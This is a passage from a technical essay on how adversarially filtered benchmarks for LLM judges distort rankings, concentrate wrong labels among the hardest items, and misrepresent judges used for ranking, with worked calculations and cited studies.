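| ChatGPT (the filter) | 79.0% | 32.0% | 47.0 points |
| Llama 2 70B | 77.0% | 32.6% | 44.4 points |

Zeng and colleagues warn that their filtering procedure makes the test harder for ChatGPT. Llama 2 was not used in the filtering, but its score fell almost as much as ChatGPT's from the natural pairs to the adversarial ones. PaLM 2 led Llama 2 by 5 points on the natural pairs and by 28 on the adversarial ones.

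Llama 2 may have favoured polished answers, as ChatGPT did. But the wrong answers would probably have misled it even without the filter, because Zeng and colleagues designed them to mislead. Scores on the unfiltered candidates would separate the effect of the filter from that of the design. Without those scores, PaLM 2's 28-point lead could reflect better judgement or less similarity to ChatGPT.

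### Panels of several models

A benchmark maker can avoid relying on one model by filtering with a panel. VL-RewardBench, for example, kept pairs that four small judges all missed. Phang and colleagues suggested combining several filters, which they expected to reduce the penalty on any one model but not the share of disputed items. They did not test this.

The effect depends on how the panel's verdicts are combined. Suppose each judge on a panel is 80% accurate on 1,000 pairs. They all miss the same 100 pairs because they favour long answers, and each independently misses one in nine of the other 900. Their errors correlate at 0.44, the average that *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found on RewardBench. The test maker keeps only the pairs that every judge misses, then tests two new judges that are also 80% accurate, one that shares the panel's bias towards long answers and one that makes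 only independent errors.

| Judges on the panel | Pairs kept | Pairs kept because of the shared flaw | New judge with the flaw | New judge without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 50% | 44% | 80% |
| 2 | 111 | 90% | 9% | 80% |
| 3 | 101 | 99% | 1% | 80% |

The panel keeps only the pairs that all three judges get wrong. This removes individual errors but leaves shared ones, so the hard subset almost entirely tests whether a judge favours long answers. Adding a fourth judge without this bias would cut the subset to about 20 pairs but hardly change the mix, because that judge misses a fifth of the pairs that test for the bias and a fifth of the others.

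The maker could instead pool items that different judges got wrong, taking 200 from a judge with the flaw and 200 from a judge without it. The new judge with the flaw would then score about 62%. Pooling averages the two filters' biases so that neither dominates, but it does not remove them.

Keeping only the questions that every model on a panel fails selects for difficulty only if the shared errors reflect real difficulty, which can't be determined from the panel's verdicts alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Keeping only the questions that all 15 models failed would leave 1.6% of them. Keeping those that the majority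 vote failed would leave 15.7%, and the best model would get at least 39% of those right.

Mixing model families helps little here. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the three most correlated pairs of judges all came from different model families. Cutting that panel to the best judge from each of seven families lowered the equivalent number of independent judges from 2.18 to 1.93. Mixing strong and weak judges works better by this measure. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, adding five small judges to six leading ones raised the equivalent number from 1.88 to 3.83. The larger panel's errors are less alike, but all its judges could still share a particular flaw.

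### Weaker filters

A filter much weaker than the judges being ranked distorts their ranking less because it shares fewer of their errors, but for the same reason it makes the test only slightly harder for them. In the calculation from *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, leading judges score 92% on the full pool and 89% on the pairs that a small judge misses, so filtering adds three points of room for improvement.

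The strength of the filter also determines which models the test can separate. ImageNet-A is a set of photographs that the image classifier ResNet-50 got wrong. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it. Among stronger models, each extra point of accuracy on ordinary photographs came with at least eight extra points on ImageNet-A. A benchmark like this can make modest progress look dramatic, and it gives almost no information about how the weaker models rank.

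Filtering out questions that a weak model can answer may still leave many that a stronger model can answer. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) took 11,990 four-option questions from an exam for human judges in Ukraine and tried to remove those that a model can answer from the options alone. Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options, in eight random orders, and dropped questions that it got right at least five times. Without seeing the question, Haiku scored 20.4% on the remaining 8,128, below the 25% expected from guessing, while GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%.

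For each of 12 other models, Ovcharov measured how often it picked the same option as Haiku, the filter, and how much lower it scored on the kept questions than on the dropped ones. Models that agreed more with Haiku had larger drops in score, with a correlation of 0.89. Much of that correlation came from Llama 3.1 8B, whose answers barely depended on the options and were "A" 92% of the time. Without it, the correlation was 0.58. This filter selected for something other than difficulty, but the mechanism is the same as with judges A and B.

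Agent-RewardBench's preference for pairs of medium difficulty should weaken the effect, since a pair doesn't need every filter model to fail on it.

### Leaving the filter models out of the ranking

Phang and colleagues advise against using the filter model to measure how hard the filtered test is. Leaving that model out of the ranking also removes the most obvious unfairness. In the opening example, this drops A but leaves B at 32% and C at 80%.

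The test's maker could also exclude models related to the filter, but it is hard to know which models those are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choices. Coming from the same company was associated with about 7 points more agreement, and having the same architecture with about 8. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture.

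In a second dataset, Kim and colleagues found two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X, that gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed. They knew of no public link between the two. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a sentence-comparison task. Gemini was 68% accurate on the whole set but would have scored about 26% on only the items Claude missed. Excluding Anthropic's models from the ranking would not have changed Gemini's score.

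Comparing models from the filter's family with models from other families can reveal bias, but differences in ability can confound the comparison. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, compared 15 models from the five families used in its filtering with three models from other families. The filter families included some of the strongest models on the test, so a difference in average scores could come from ability or from the filter. A more informative test measures how far each model's score falls from a random sample of the pool to the hard subset, and checks whether the fall is larger for models whose errors correlate more strongly with the filter's.

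### Items written by people

Having people write the items doesn't remove the distortion if a model decides which items count. For the ANLI dataset, people wrote sentence pairs that were meant to make a model choose the wrong label. The target model was BERT in the first round and RoBERTa in the next two. Phang and colleagues found that most models scored at chance on those later rounds, but RoBERTa scored clearly below chance. A question-answering dataset built in a similar way also seemed to lower its target models' scores the most. Stronger models still tended to do better on both datasets, so the distortion was milder than with the strongest AFLite filters. Phang and colleagues had too few datasets and target models to draw a firm conclusion.

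People who write test items by hand can also target a known weakness. Zeng and colleagues wrote 46 of the pairs in LLMBar this way, inspired by the kinds they had already generated. On these, GPT-4 scored 75%, PaLM 2 62%, ChatGPT 37% and Llama 2 30%, much the same pattern as on the adversarial part as a whole.

Testing items on people adds a check that doesn't depend on any model. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) describes AdvQA, which began with 399 questions collected through competitions between people and models. Expert editing and tournaments that produced 780 human answers left 182 questions, and the paper checks whether people did better on these than models. This can catch questions that nobody can answer, but it can't rule out questions that are harder for one family of models than for another of equal ability, because people may find those questions as easy as the rest.

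## Why wrong and ambiguous labels gather among the hardest items

So far, we have counted a judge as wrong whenever it disagreed with an item's label, but sometimes the judge is right and the label is wrong. Such items are rare in a decent pool, but a filter that keeps disagreements keeps nearly all of them and discards most correctly labeled items.

### How 3% becomes 37%

Suppose a pool has 1,000 pairs, 30 of them mislabelled, and the filter keeps every pair where its judge disagrees with the label. The judge picks the truly better answer 95% of the time. On the 970 correctly labelled pairs, it disagrees with the label when it is wrong, which is 48.5 times on average. On the 30 mislabelled pairs, it disagrees when it is right, which is 28.5 times on average. The hard subset therefore has about 77 pairs, 37% of them mislabelled, and a perfect judge would score about 63% on it.

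If $e$ is the share of wrong labels in the pool and $s$ is the filter judge's true accuracy, the share $m$ of wrong labels in the hard subset follows from

$$\frac{m}{1-m} = \frac{e}{1-e}\cdot\frac{s}{1-s}$$

| Filter judge's accuracy | 1% of labels wrong | 3% of labels wrong | 5% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4% | 11% | 17% |
| 90% | 8% | 22% | 32% |
| 95% | 16% | 37% | 50% |
| 99% | 50% | 75% | 84% |

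A better filter judge makes the problem worse because it makes fewer errors of its own, so wrong labels make up a larger share of the items selected as hard. A 3% rate of wrong labels is realistic. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites audits that found errors in about 3% of the test items in ten widely used vision benchmarks and about 6% of the questions in heavily used parts of MMLU.

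Wrong labels also shrink the score differences between judges. If a new judge has true accuracy $t$ and its errors are unrelated to the filter's, it scores $m + (1-2m)t$ on the hard subset, where $m$ is the share of labels in that subset that are wrong. When $m$ is 37%, a judge that is 90% accurate scores 60%, less than 3 points below a perfect judge. When $m$ is above 50%, more accurate judges score lower. For example, if 3% of the labels in the pool are wrong and the filter judge is 99% accurate, a perfect judge scores 25% on the hard subset and a judge that is 80% accurate scores 35%.

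Requiring repeated failures helps against chance errors but not against wrong labels. If the filter judge's errors in the example were pure chance, keeping only the pairs it missed twice would leave about 27 mislabelled pairs and 2 or 3 correctly labelled ones. If its errors all recurred, the share of wrong labels would stay at 37%. Real judges fall somewhere between these two cases.

The hardest items in Land and Bikel's study of seven benchmarks were the 27 on which all 108 generative models in their panel disagreed with the label. Land and Bikel read all 27 and concluded that 22 were mislabelled and the other five had no clearly better answer.

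### Close calls are also harder to label

Selecting pairs of answers that are close in quality can raise the share of wrong labels even when no model acts as a filter. Suppose each label records one person's choice between two answers, made according to the Bradley–Terry formula. The label is wrong about 2% of the time when the quality gap is 4 and 27% of the time when it is 1. A majority vote of three people lowers the 27% only to about 18%. When the gap is zero, neither answer is better, so there is no right label however many people vote.

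This applies more to labels based on someone's preference than to those that come from running code or checking a final number. The MT-Bench Hard pairs, which match answers that GPT-4 rated similarly, have preference-based labels. Land and Bikel flagged 18% of them as suspect, compared with 4 to 7% of the LLMBar pairs in the same part of RewardBench. The 18% represents only eight pairs, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is in the expected direction. The low agreement among annotators on the items left after AFLite filtering also fits this pattern.

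### Telling a wrong label from a hard item

Hard items and mislabelled items both have low success rates, but comparing weak and strong models often separates them. Weak models guess on these pairs, so they match the label about half the time whether or not it is correct. Strong models pick the better answer more often, so they match a correct label more often than weak models do and a wrong label less often.

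Land and Bikel turned this into a test. They had already estimated the abilities of their 114 models. For each item, they fitted the four-parameter IRT curve twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0, letting the item's discrimination, difficulty and floor vary both times. As ability increases, the chance of matching the label can rise toward certainty with a ceiling of 1, but falls toward zero with a ceiling of 0. They flagged an item if the falling curve made the observed answers more probable than the other curve did, and used the size of the difference to rank items from most to least suspicious.

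Items were ranked poorly when the ceiling was fitted freely and low values were taken as the warning sign, though this method would have been simpler. Of the 19,164 items fitted, 12,357 got a ceiling above 0.999 and 151 got one below 0.001, so the ceiling could not separate the items within either group. The fitting could also settle on a bad solution. It gave one mislabelled item from RewardBench 2 a ceiling of 0.73, which looks only mildly odd, although the falling curve fitted that item better.

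The comparison flagged 874 items, or about 5%. Among the 200 most suspicious, 95% were mislabelled, not counting items whose label was a matter of taste. Across all 874, 81% were mislabelled or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. That 3% is roughly 550 items, so the comparison missed around two in five of the doubtful labels.

Most of the signal comes from disagreement among strong models. When Land and Bikel simply ranked items by how many of the ten ablest models disagreed with the label, 91.5% of the top 200 were mislabelled. The curve comparison is better, but it needs a large panel. They checked how often the top 100 items were mislabelled as the panel shrank:

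| Models in the panel | Curve comparison | Disagreement among the ten ablest |
|---|---|---|
| 114 | 98% | 89% |
| 57 | 97% | 88% |
| 29 | 90% | 86% |
| 15 | 85% | 85% |
| 7 | 71% | 75% |

With only seven models, the second method, counting disagreements among all of them, does slightly better than fitting curves. A benchmark maker with a dozen judges therefore loses little by using disagreement counts.

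GPT-5.4 judged whether each label was wrong, so all of these percentages depend on its verdicts. Land and Bikel gave it each item along with up to three models' arguments for the official answer and up to three for the leading alternative. "95% mislabelled" therefore means that GPT-5.4 agreed with the flag on 95% of the items. The method flags items when strong models reject the label, and GPT-5.4 is a strong model, so its verdicts are not independent of the flags. Removing GPT-5.4 from the panel barely changed the ranking, but that doesn't rule out a bias that GPT-5.4 shares with the other strong models.

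Land and Bikel also reviewed the most suspicious items by hand, except those from GPQA, the expert-written science test. They found that GPT-5.4 caught many real failures but sometimes defended a label when the choice was a matter of taste. Some of their own verdicts are strict. For example, they count one geometry pair as mislabelled because the official answer is missing brackets in a formula, although both answers reach the right number.

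GPQA Diamond gives a rough idea of how often the method raises false alarms. Two experts had to answer each question correctly before it entered the set, and Land and Bikel treated all its labels as right. Their method flagged 6 of the 165 questions, and would have flagged 7 or 8 if its flags had been spread at random across all the items. Either some of GPQA's labels are wrong, or the method flags correctly labelled expert questions about as often as it flags items in general. Land and Bikel favour the second explanation. GPQA's wrong options are meant to tempt people with partial knowledge, and on the flagged questions weak models guessed while strong models converged on the same tempting option. A wrong label would produce the same pattern, so they recommend using the flags to choose which items to review, not to change labels automatically.

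### Where the wrong labels come from

The most common cause of wrong and ambiguous labels that Land and Bikel found was a mechanical rule for deciding which answer is better. The clearest example is RM-Bench, whose hard pairs set a short, plain correct answer against a long, formatted wrong one. The short answer is often too short to be useful. For a question about how to make escargot, the answer labelled better summarises the recipe in one sentence, while the other gives ingredients, measurements and cooking times. Land and Bikel flagged 32% of the hard chat pairs, compared with 13% of the normal ones and 15% of the easy ones. Some of the "style bias" that judges show on these pairs is therefore a reasonable preference for an answer that someone could follow. In RM-Bench's code, maths and safety sections, Land and Bikel flagged the hard pairs at about the same rate as the easy ones.

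Automatic checkers also let faulty labels through. In one RewardBench coding pair, the task was to round an average to the nearest integer. The official answer always rounds down, but none of the unit tests covered a case where that gives the wrong result. JudgeBench used two graders to check answers, yet it kept a faulty pair in which both answers gave the correct number, 4. The official winner ended with "bold 4", echoing the instruction to put the answer in bold, and the second grader read its answer as "bold". The graders' disagreement should have removed the pair.

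Other errors came from the source datasets. In one question from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Marin and Nancy each eat 4 apples a day, and the task is to work out how many they eat in 30 days. The official answer is 150. The multiple-choice version that Land and Bikel tested kept that answer and did not offer the correct one, 240. JudgeBench includes a physics question from MMLU-Pro in which a hawk drops its prey. The prey travels 209.1 metres, but the answer key gives 198.7. JudgeBench pairs an answer of 198.7 with one of 202.7 and labels the first as better, although both are wrong.

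The remaining items have no single best answer. In one, the judge has to pick the more creative of two slogans for an environmental group. Another describes a carriage ride whose first paid hour costs $15 and "each hour after that is twice the cost", which could mean that the price doubles every hour or that all later hours cost $30. Land and Bikel note that pairs like these can still be useful for training, where noise averages out over many examples. In a benchmark, judges earn or miss a point on each one for no good reason.

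### A reward model that agrees with the errors

A judge can score higher because of wrong labels if it has learned to agree with them. Land and Bikel measured how often each reward model chose the official answer on the preference items they had flagged. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, which scores highly on RewardBench 2, chose that answer 78% of the time, compared with 38% for the other reward models. On a hard subset with 37% wrong labels, a 40-point lead on those items would add about 15 points to the total score.

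The model's developers trained it on 40 million pairs from public preference datasets, which may overlap with the benchmarks or their sources. The developers may also have used public benchmarks to guide how they tuned their data and chose between versions. The model's answers alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, and the training data is not public. The model might also have learned the same labelling habits without any overlap or benchmark tuning. On factual multiple-choice questions, it showed no unusual agreement with wrong labels.

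### Cutting off the hardest items

If wrong labels gather among the hardest items, a benchmark maker could remove those items. Tang and colleagues did this in RankJudge, which tests judges on multi-turn conversations.

GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of conversations about the same document, which was a machine-learning paper, a biomedical abstract or a company's annual report. One conversation in each pair has a deliberate flaw in a single turn. The flaw is one of seven types, such as contradicting an earlier statement, inventing an answer, or failing to ask what an ambiguous question means. The judge has to name the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw, and gets credit only if all three are right. For three-turn conversations, a random guess has a 1 in 42 chance of being right.

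The instructions to GPT-5.5 specified which flaw to insert and where, so each pair has a label before any judge sees it. The label can still be wrong, because the flaw may not come out as planned. GPT-5.5 also checked the results and rejected 130 of the 174 pairs that were meant to contain a disorganised answer, often because the answer was still clear. After all the checks, 821 of the 1,200 pairs remained.

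Tang and colleagues then ran 21 judges on these pairs and fitted the equivalent of a Rasch model, which rated each judge's ability and each pair's difficulty. They dropped 118 pairs that every judge got right or every judge got wrong, because these pairs don't help show which judge is better. They then removed 17 pairs that failed a human audit, followed by the hardest 5% (34 pairs), which left 652 pairs.

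The audit covered 120 of the 703 pairs left after the unanimous pairs were removed. It found 17 bad pairs, nearly all at the hard end, in which either the label was wrong or the flaw could fairly count as more than one type. But the auditors could tell which pairs were hard because they saw every judge's verdict. They were also instructed to start with pairs that nearly all judges missed and to be suspicious when strong judges failed where weak ones succeeded. Looking harder at the hard pairs would lead them to find more faults there.

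The cut also can't have removed all the bad labels. If the 120 pairs were a random sample, as the main text of the paper states, about 100 of the 703 pairs were bad. The audit and the cut removed 51 pairs between them, so at least 50 or so bad ones remain, or 7 to 8% of the published set. (An appendix describes the auditors as working through the pairs already under suspicion. In that case the true number is lower.)

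As a second check, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 100 pairs from each of three difficulty bands and tested it on pairs that had passed the audit. Training on pairs from the easiest 60% gave more than twice the score of training on pairs from the hardest 20%. Wrong labels would cause this gap, but so would correct labels on pairs too hard for a small model to learn from. The hardest 20% is also four times as large as the portion they removed.

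Putting the 34 cut pairs back hardly changed the ranking. The rank correlation with the published order was at least 0.997, and the top ten judges kept their places. This is reassuring about RankJudge, but it is weak evidence about benchmarks made up entirely of hard items, because the 34 pairs are only 5% of the set and most judges fail on most of them, so they can't change any judge's rank much. A benchmark of only the hardest 5% would be full of the pairs that Tang and colleagues trust least.

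### When the label depends on who wrote the item

Labels can also favour one judge without being wrong. Tang and colleagues repeated the construction with Claude Opus 4.7 instead of GPT-5.5 writing the conversations, and ran the same 21 judges. GPT-5.5 fell from 2nd place to 7th, and Opus 4.7 rose from 11th to 3rd. The other 19 judges kept almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.979. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first both times.

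The second set had only 107 usable pairs, so exact ranks are unreliable. On the published set, the judges in 3rd to 9th place are within 93 rating points of each other, with margins of error of about 50 points. With so few pairs, those margins would be around two and a half times wider. GPT-5.5's fall could be partly noise, but both models did better on their own conversations, and Opus 4.7 climbed a long way.

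Tang and colleagues call this self-preference. The term usually means that a judge favours its own writing, but here the same model wrote both conversations in each pair. More likely, the writer model's interpretation of "evasion" or "disorganised" sets the official answer, and the same model applies that interpretation when it judges. If so, the advantage should be largest where the types of flaw are hardest to tell apart. Tang and colleagues don't report results by type for the second set, so this remains a guess.

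### The objection: strong models can share a real error

Deleting items because strong models disagree with their labels assumes that the models are right. That assumption is doubtful because leading judges from different companies make many of the same errors, as the previous section described.

Suppose 30 pairs in a pool of 1,000 are mislabelled, and that all the leading judges also miss the same 20 correctly labelled pairs because they favour any answer with confident-looking citations. If they judge every other pair correctly, including the mislabelled ones, they disagree with the label on 50 pairs and their measured accuracy is 95%. If the benchmark's maker deletes those 50 pairs, measured accuracy rises to 100% and the benchmark no longer shows the weakness. If someone reads the 50 pairs and corrects only the 30 wrong labels, the judges score 98%, which is their true accuracy.

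RankJudge may have lost some valid hard pairs in this way. Tang and colleagues cut the hardest 5% of pairs, and 23 of those 34 were about a failure to ask for clarification. This removed 18% of the pairs with that flaw but only 2% of the others. Weak judges often mistook the flaw for evasion, and the best four sometimes did too, so this could be a real weakness that all judges share. However, 11 of the 17 bad pairs found in the audit were also of this type, which suggests that the pairs themselves were at fault. The auditors had read the judges' arguments, though, and may have been swayed by them.

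Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* They sampled items from fifteen older benchmarks on which models scored so well that many people blamed the remaining errors on bad labels. They read every sampled item that at least one model got wrong, then corrected or removed only the faulty ones. The table shows four of the text benchmarks.

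| Benchmark | Average errors per model, before | After | Share of errors due to bad items |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (short maths problems) | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |
| MMLU high-school maths | 20.5 | 19.5 | 5% |

The share ranged from 0% to 93% across the text benchmarks, so the assumption that remaining errors are just bad labels was right for some benchmarks and badly wrong for others. In one Winograd question, a person stirs coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea "because it got full of ink", and the model must say what "it" refers to. Most of the models tested, which were leading ones in January 2025, answered the pen. A benchmark maker who deleted questions that most strong models missed would have deleted this one, although its label is right and people find it easy.

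### Human review after filtering

Two image benchmarks from 2026 show what it takes to read through the filtered items. Neither tests judges, but both select items that models get wrong, so they have the same problem with wrong and ambiguous labels.

In *ARCH-B*, Parikh and García del Castillo y López (2026) test whether models can tell that photographs, floor plans and other drawings show the same building. They generated 2,200 four-choice questions and tried them on four models. Humans then reviewed the 1,013 questions that at most two models got right. Two researchers looked at every question in the final benchmark and could try to answer it themselves. They rejected any question that either of them thought was unsolvable. The reviewers knew how many of the four models had answered correctly but not which answers the models had given, so their review was more independent than RankJudge's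 audit.

| Filter models that were right | Questions sent to review | Kept | Share kept | Other models' accuracy on the kept questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 147 | 33 | 22% | 29% |
| 1 of 4 | 256 | 77 | 30% | 41% |
| 2 of 4 | 610 | 244 | 40% | 59% |

The hardest questions were the least likely to reach the final set. This could mean that bad items gather among them, but the researchers also balanced the set across types of question, and some rejected questions may have been valid but too hard for the reviewers. On the 33 questions that all four filter models had missed, other models scored only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. Paid participants without architectural training scored 35% on the whole benchmark, so the evidence that people can solve these questions comes mainly from the two researchers.

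*SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses generated images that contradict expectations, such as a chair with five legs or a bagel where a roll of tape should be. It keeps only questions that Gemini 3.5 Flash got wrong, and people then checked every one. A failure might mean the model saw what it expected to see, but it might also mean the image generator had drawn the wrong number of legs. For counting questions, *SABRE* therefore takes the official answer from the finished image rather than the instructions given to the generator. Reviewers could also correct a question or its answer, or have a small part of the image redrawn, which saves items that a stricter process would discard.

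Lan and colleagues' reviewers could see the official answers and the filter model's answers, which may have made them quicker to accept an item. Careful checking matters most in the section where one object replaces another. When asked whether the original object was still visible in the edited image, Gemini 3.5 Flash never gave the official answer, "no", and the five other models gave it between 3% and 33% of the time. Lan and colleagues attribute these low scores to models relying on expectation over the image. But the models would give the same answers if reviewers had overlooked another copy of the object, such as a second roll of tape in a crowded warehouse scene.

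## What accuracy on close calls says about a judge used for ranking

Even with perfect labels and no bias from a filter model, a hard subset can put judges in the wrong order for a particular job. People often use AI judges to rank things, such as chat models or student essays. A ranking draws on every kind of pair, from obvious differences to near ties, but a hard subset covers only the near ties. Whether this changes the order of the judges depends on how they differ.

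### When selection reverses the order

Suppose judge A picks the better answer on 98% of easy items and 60% of hard ones, while judge B does so on 90% and 70%. If 80% of the items they judge in practice are easy, A is right 90.4% of the time (0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 60) and B 86.0%, even though B leads by 10 points on the hard items.

If a share $h$ of the items is hard, A scores $98 - 38h$ and B scores $90 - 20h$. The scores are equal when $h$ is 8/18, or about 44%. A benchmark of only hard items ranks B first, but B is the better choice only when more than about 44% of the user's own items are hard.

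Judge A might evaluate answers carefully but decide by length when two are close, while judge B might have more subject knowledge but sometimes choose a plainly wrong answer because it is neatly formatted.

### When selection only shrinks the difference

In other cases the order is safe. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add one number per judge to the Bradley–Terry formula. They apply it to the quality of whole chat models, but it works the same way for single answers:

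$$P(\text{judge prefers } i \text{ to } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma(q_i-q_j)}}$$

$\gamma$ is the judge's sensitivity to the quality gap. A judge with a sensitivity near zero is guessing, while one with a high sensitivity is nearly always right even when the gap is modest. In one panel of eight judges, Xu and colleagues estimated sensitivities from 0.046 for a distilled DeepSeek model to 3.511 for a Kimi model. As with discrimination in IRT, only the ratios are meaningful. The estimates also measure agreement with the panel's own ranking, so a judge could earn a high sensitivity by sharing the panel's mistakes. They still seem useful, because when Xu and colleagues used them to weight ten judges' verdicts on 20 chat models, the rank correlation with human votes rose from 0.970 to 0.996.

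If judges differ only in sensitivity, the more sensitive one is more accurate at every gap above zero, and therefore on any mix of gaps. Selecting close calls can't reverse their true order, but it can make the difference in accuracy too small to detect.

Take two judges with sensitivities of 1 and 2. At a gap of 0.2, their chances of success are 55.0% and 59.9%. The number of pairs each judge needs to see, if each gets its own random sample, is roughly

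$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here 1.96 is the usual threshold for a two-sided 5% test, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At a gap of 0.2, the required sample is 7.85 × 0.488 / 0.0489², or about 1,600 pairs for each judge. At a gap of 1, where the judges score 73.1% and 88.1%, it is 7.85 × 0.302 / 0.1497², or about 106 pairs.

| Quality gap | Judge with sensitivity 1 | Judge with sensitivity 2 | Pairs needed for each judge |
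|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55.0% | 59.9% | about 1,600 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 73.1% | about 290 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 88.1% | about 106 |
| 1.5 | 81.8% | 95.3% | about 84 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 98.2% | about 94 |
| 4 | 98.2% | nearly 100% | about 450 |

A gap of around 1.5 needs the fewest pairs, which fits the earlier result that a pair is most informative about a judge that gets it right 81% of the time. Very wide gaps need more pairs, but a gap of 4 still needs far fewer than a gap of 0.2.

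Benchmarks normally use the same pairs for every judge, which makes the judges easier to tell apart if they tend to err on the same pairs. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, about 800 pairs would be enough at a gap of 0.2, still more than twice the size of JudgeBench. On 350 such pairs, with independent errors, the less sensitive judge would tie or beat the more sensitive one about one time in ten.

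A benchmark maker can check whether judges differ only in sensitivity. If they do, the ratio of their log odds of success, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, is the same at every gap. For the two judges in the table, that ratio is always 2. For judges A and B, A's log odds are 1.8 times B's on easy items but 0.5 times B's on hard ones, so a single sensitivity per judge can't describe them. The check needs results at two or more levels of difficulty, so a maker who has kept only the hard items can't run it.

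### Which mistakes spoil a ranking

Even a judge's accuracy on the full range of pairs doesn't show how well it ranks, because some mistakes cancel out. Suppose two more judges, C and D, compare every pair among five texts, ten pairs in all, and someone ranks the texts by their number of wins. Judge C gets all four pairs of neighbours the wrong way round and everything else right. Judge D gets the neighbours right but prefers each of the two worst texts to each of the two best. Both judges get four pairs wrong, so both are 60% accurate.

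| | Best text | Second | Third | Fourth | Worst text | Accuracy on neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins with no mistakes | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Wins from judge C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Wins from judge D | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 100% |

Judge C ranks the texts correctly except for a tie at the top and a tie at the bottom. Judge D ranks the fourth-best text first and the second-best last. Yet on a test made only of close calls, D would score 100% and C would score 0%.

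Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, make this argument in general terms. Write $\Delta$ for the quality gap and $\sigma$ for the logistic function. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the better text wins with probability $\sigma(\Delta)$ and the worse one with probability $\sigma(-\Delta)$, and

$$\ln\sigma(\Delta)-\ln\sigma(-\Delta)=\Delta$$

A reversed verdict therefore lowers the log-likelihood of the results by exactly the gap. When the gap is 0.2, the right verdict is only 1.2 times as likely as the wrong one, so a wrong verdict is weak evidence against the judge. When the gap is 4, the right verdict is 55 times as likely, so a wrong verdict is strong evidence of a problem.

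The mistakes that reveal a bad judge may not be the ones that damage a ranking. If a judge compares every text with every other, the Bradley–Terry ranking follows the number of wins, so each wrong verdict takes one win from the better text, however far apart the two are in quality. But most texts have close rivals both above and below them, so errors on close pairs give them some wins and take others away. The best text's distant rivals are all worse than it is, so errors on those pairs can only take wins away from it. Brocai and Becker say that errors on far pairs compress the scale in this way, while noise on close pairs averages out.

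They tested the idea in a simulation where the strengths of the texts came from a normal distribution and simulated people chose between texts at random, following the Bradley–Terry probabilities. Each simulated judge agreed with the people on exactly 60% of pairs, and the judges differed only in which pairs they disagreed on. The correlation between the judge's ranking and the true one fell sharply as the disagreements moved from pairs close in strength to pairs far apart.

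An agreement rate of 60% is low for questions with a checkable answer, but not for human preferences, on which annotators often disagree with each other. When Brocai and Becker raised the agreement rate, all the judges came close to a perfect ranking, and where they made errors mattered less. It also mattered less when the judges chose at random on close pairs instead of actively disagreeing.

### Twelve results from real judges

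For real data, Brocai and Becker used 200 school reading texts, which teachers had compared in pairs for ease of understanding, and 200 essays by tenth-grade students, which people had rated from 1 to 6. Six small judges (GPT-5.4 nano and mini, two Ministral models and two Gemma models) compared the texts within each set, seeing every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. A judge's consistency is the share of pairs for which it picked the same text both times.

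Across 12 results, from six judges on two sets of texts, a judge's consistency on the quarter of pairs with the widest gaps had a rank correlation of 0.90 with how well its ranking matched the human one. For the quarter with the narrowest gaps, the correlation was only 0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few results.

Gemma 3 4B, the extreme case, was consistent on 9% of close pairs of reading texts and 46% of far ones, because it nearly always switched to whichever text came first. GPT-5.4 nano was consistent on 72% and 90%. Yet their rankings matched the teachers' about equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. Gemma's switched verdicts counted as ties, and the remaining verdicts were enough to put the texts roughly in order.

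The figure for close pairs is less solid than it looks. Working out the correlations for each set of texts from the published results gives a mixed picture:

| Consistency on | All 12 results | Reading texts | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far pairs | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Close pairs | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.83 |

On the essays, consistency on close pairs correlated well with ranking quality. Each of these correlations is based on only six judges, so neither 0.03 nor 0.83 is strong evidence on its own. The data give much stronger support to the claim that a judge needs to be consistent on far pairs than to the claim that its behaviour on close pairs is irrelevant.

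A judge can also be consistent without being accurate. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer essay is perfectly consistent but could be consistently wrong. The experiment is therefore only indirect evidence about benchmarks that score judges against labels.

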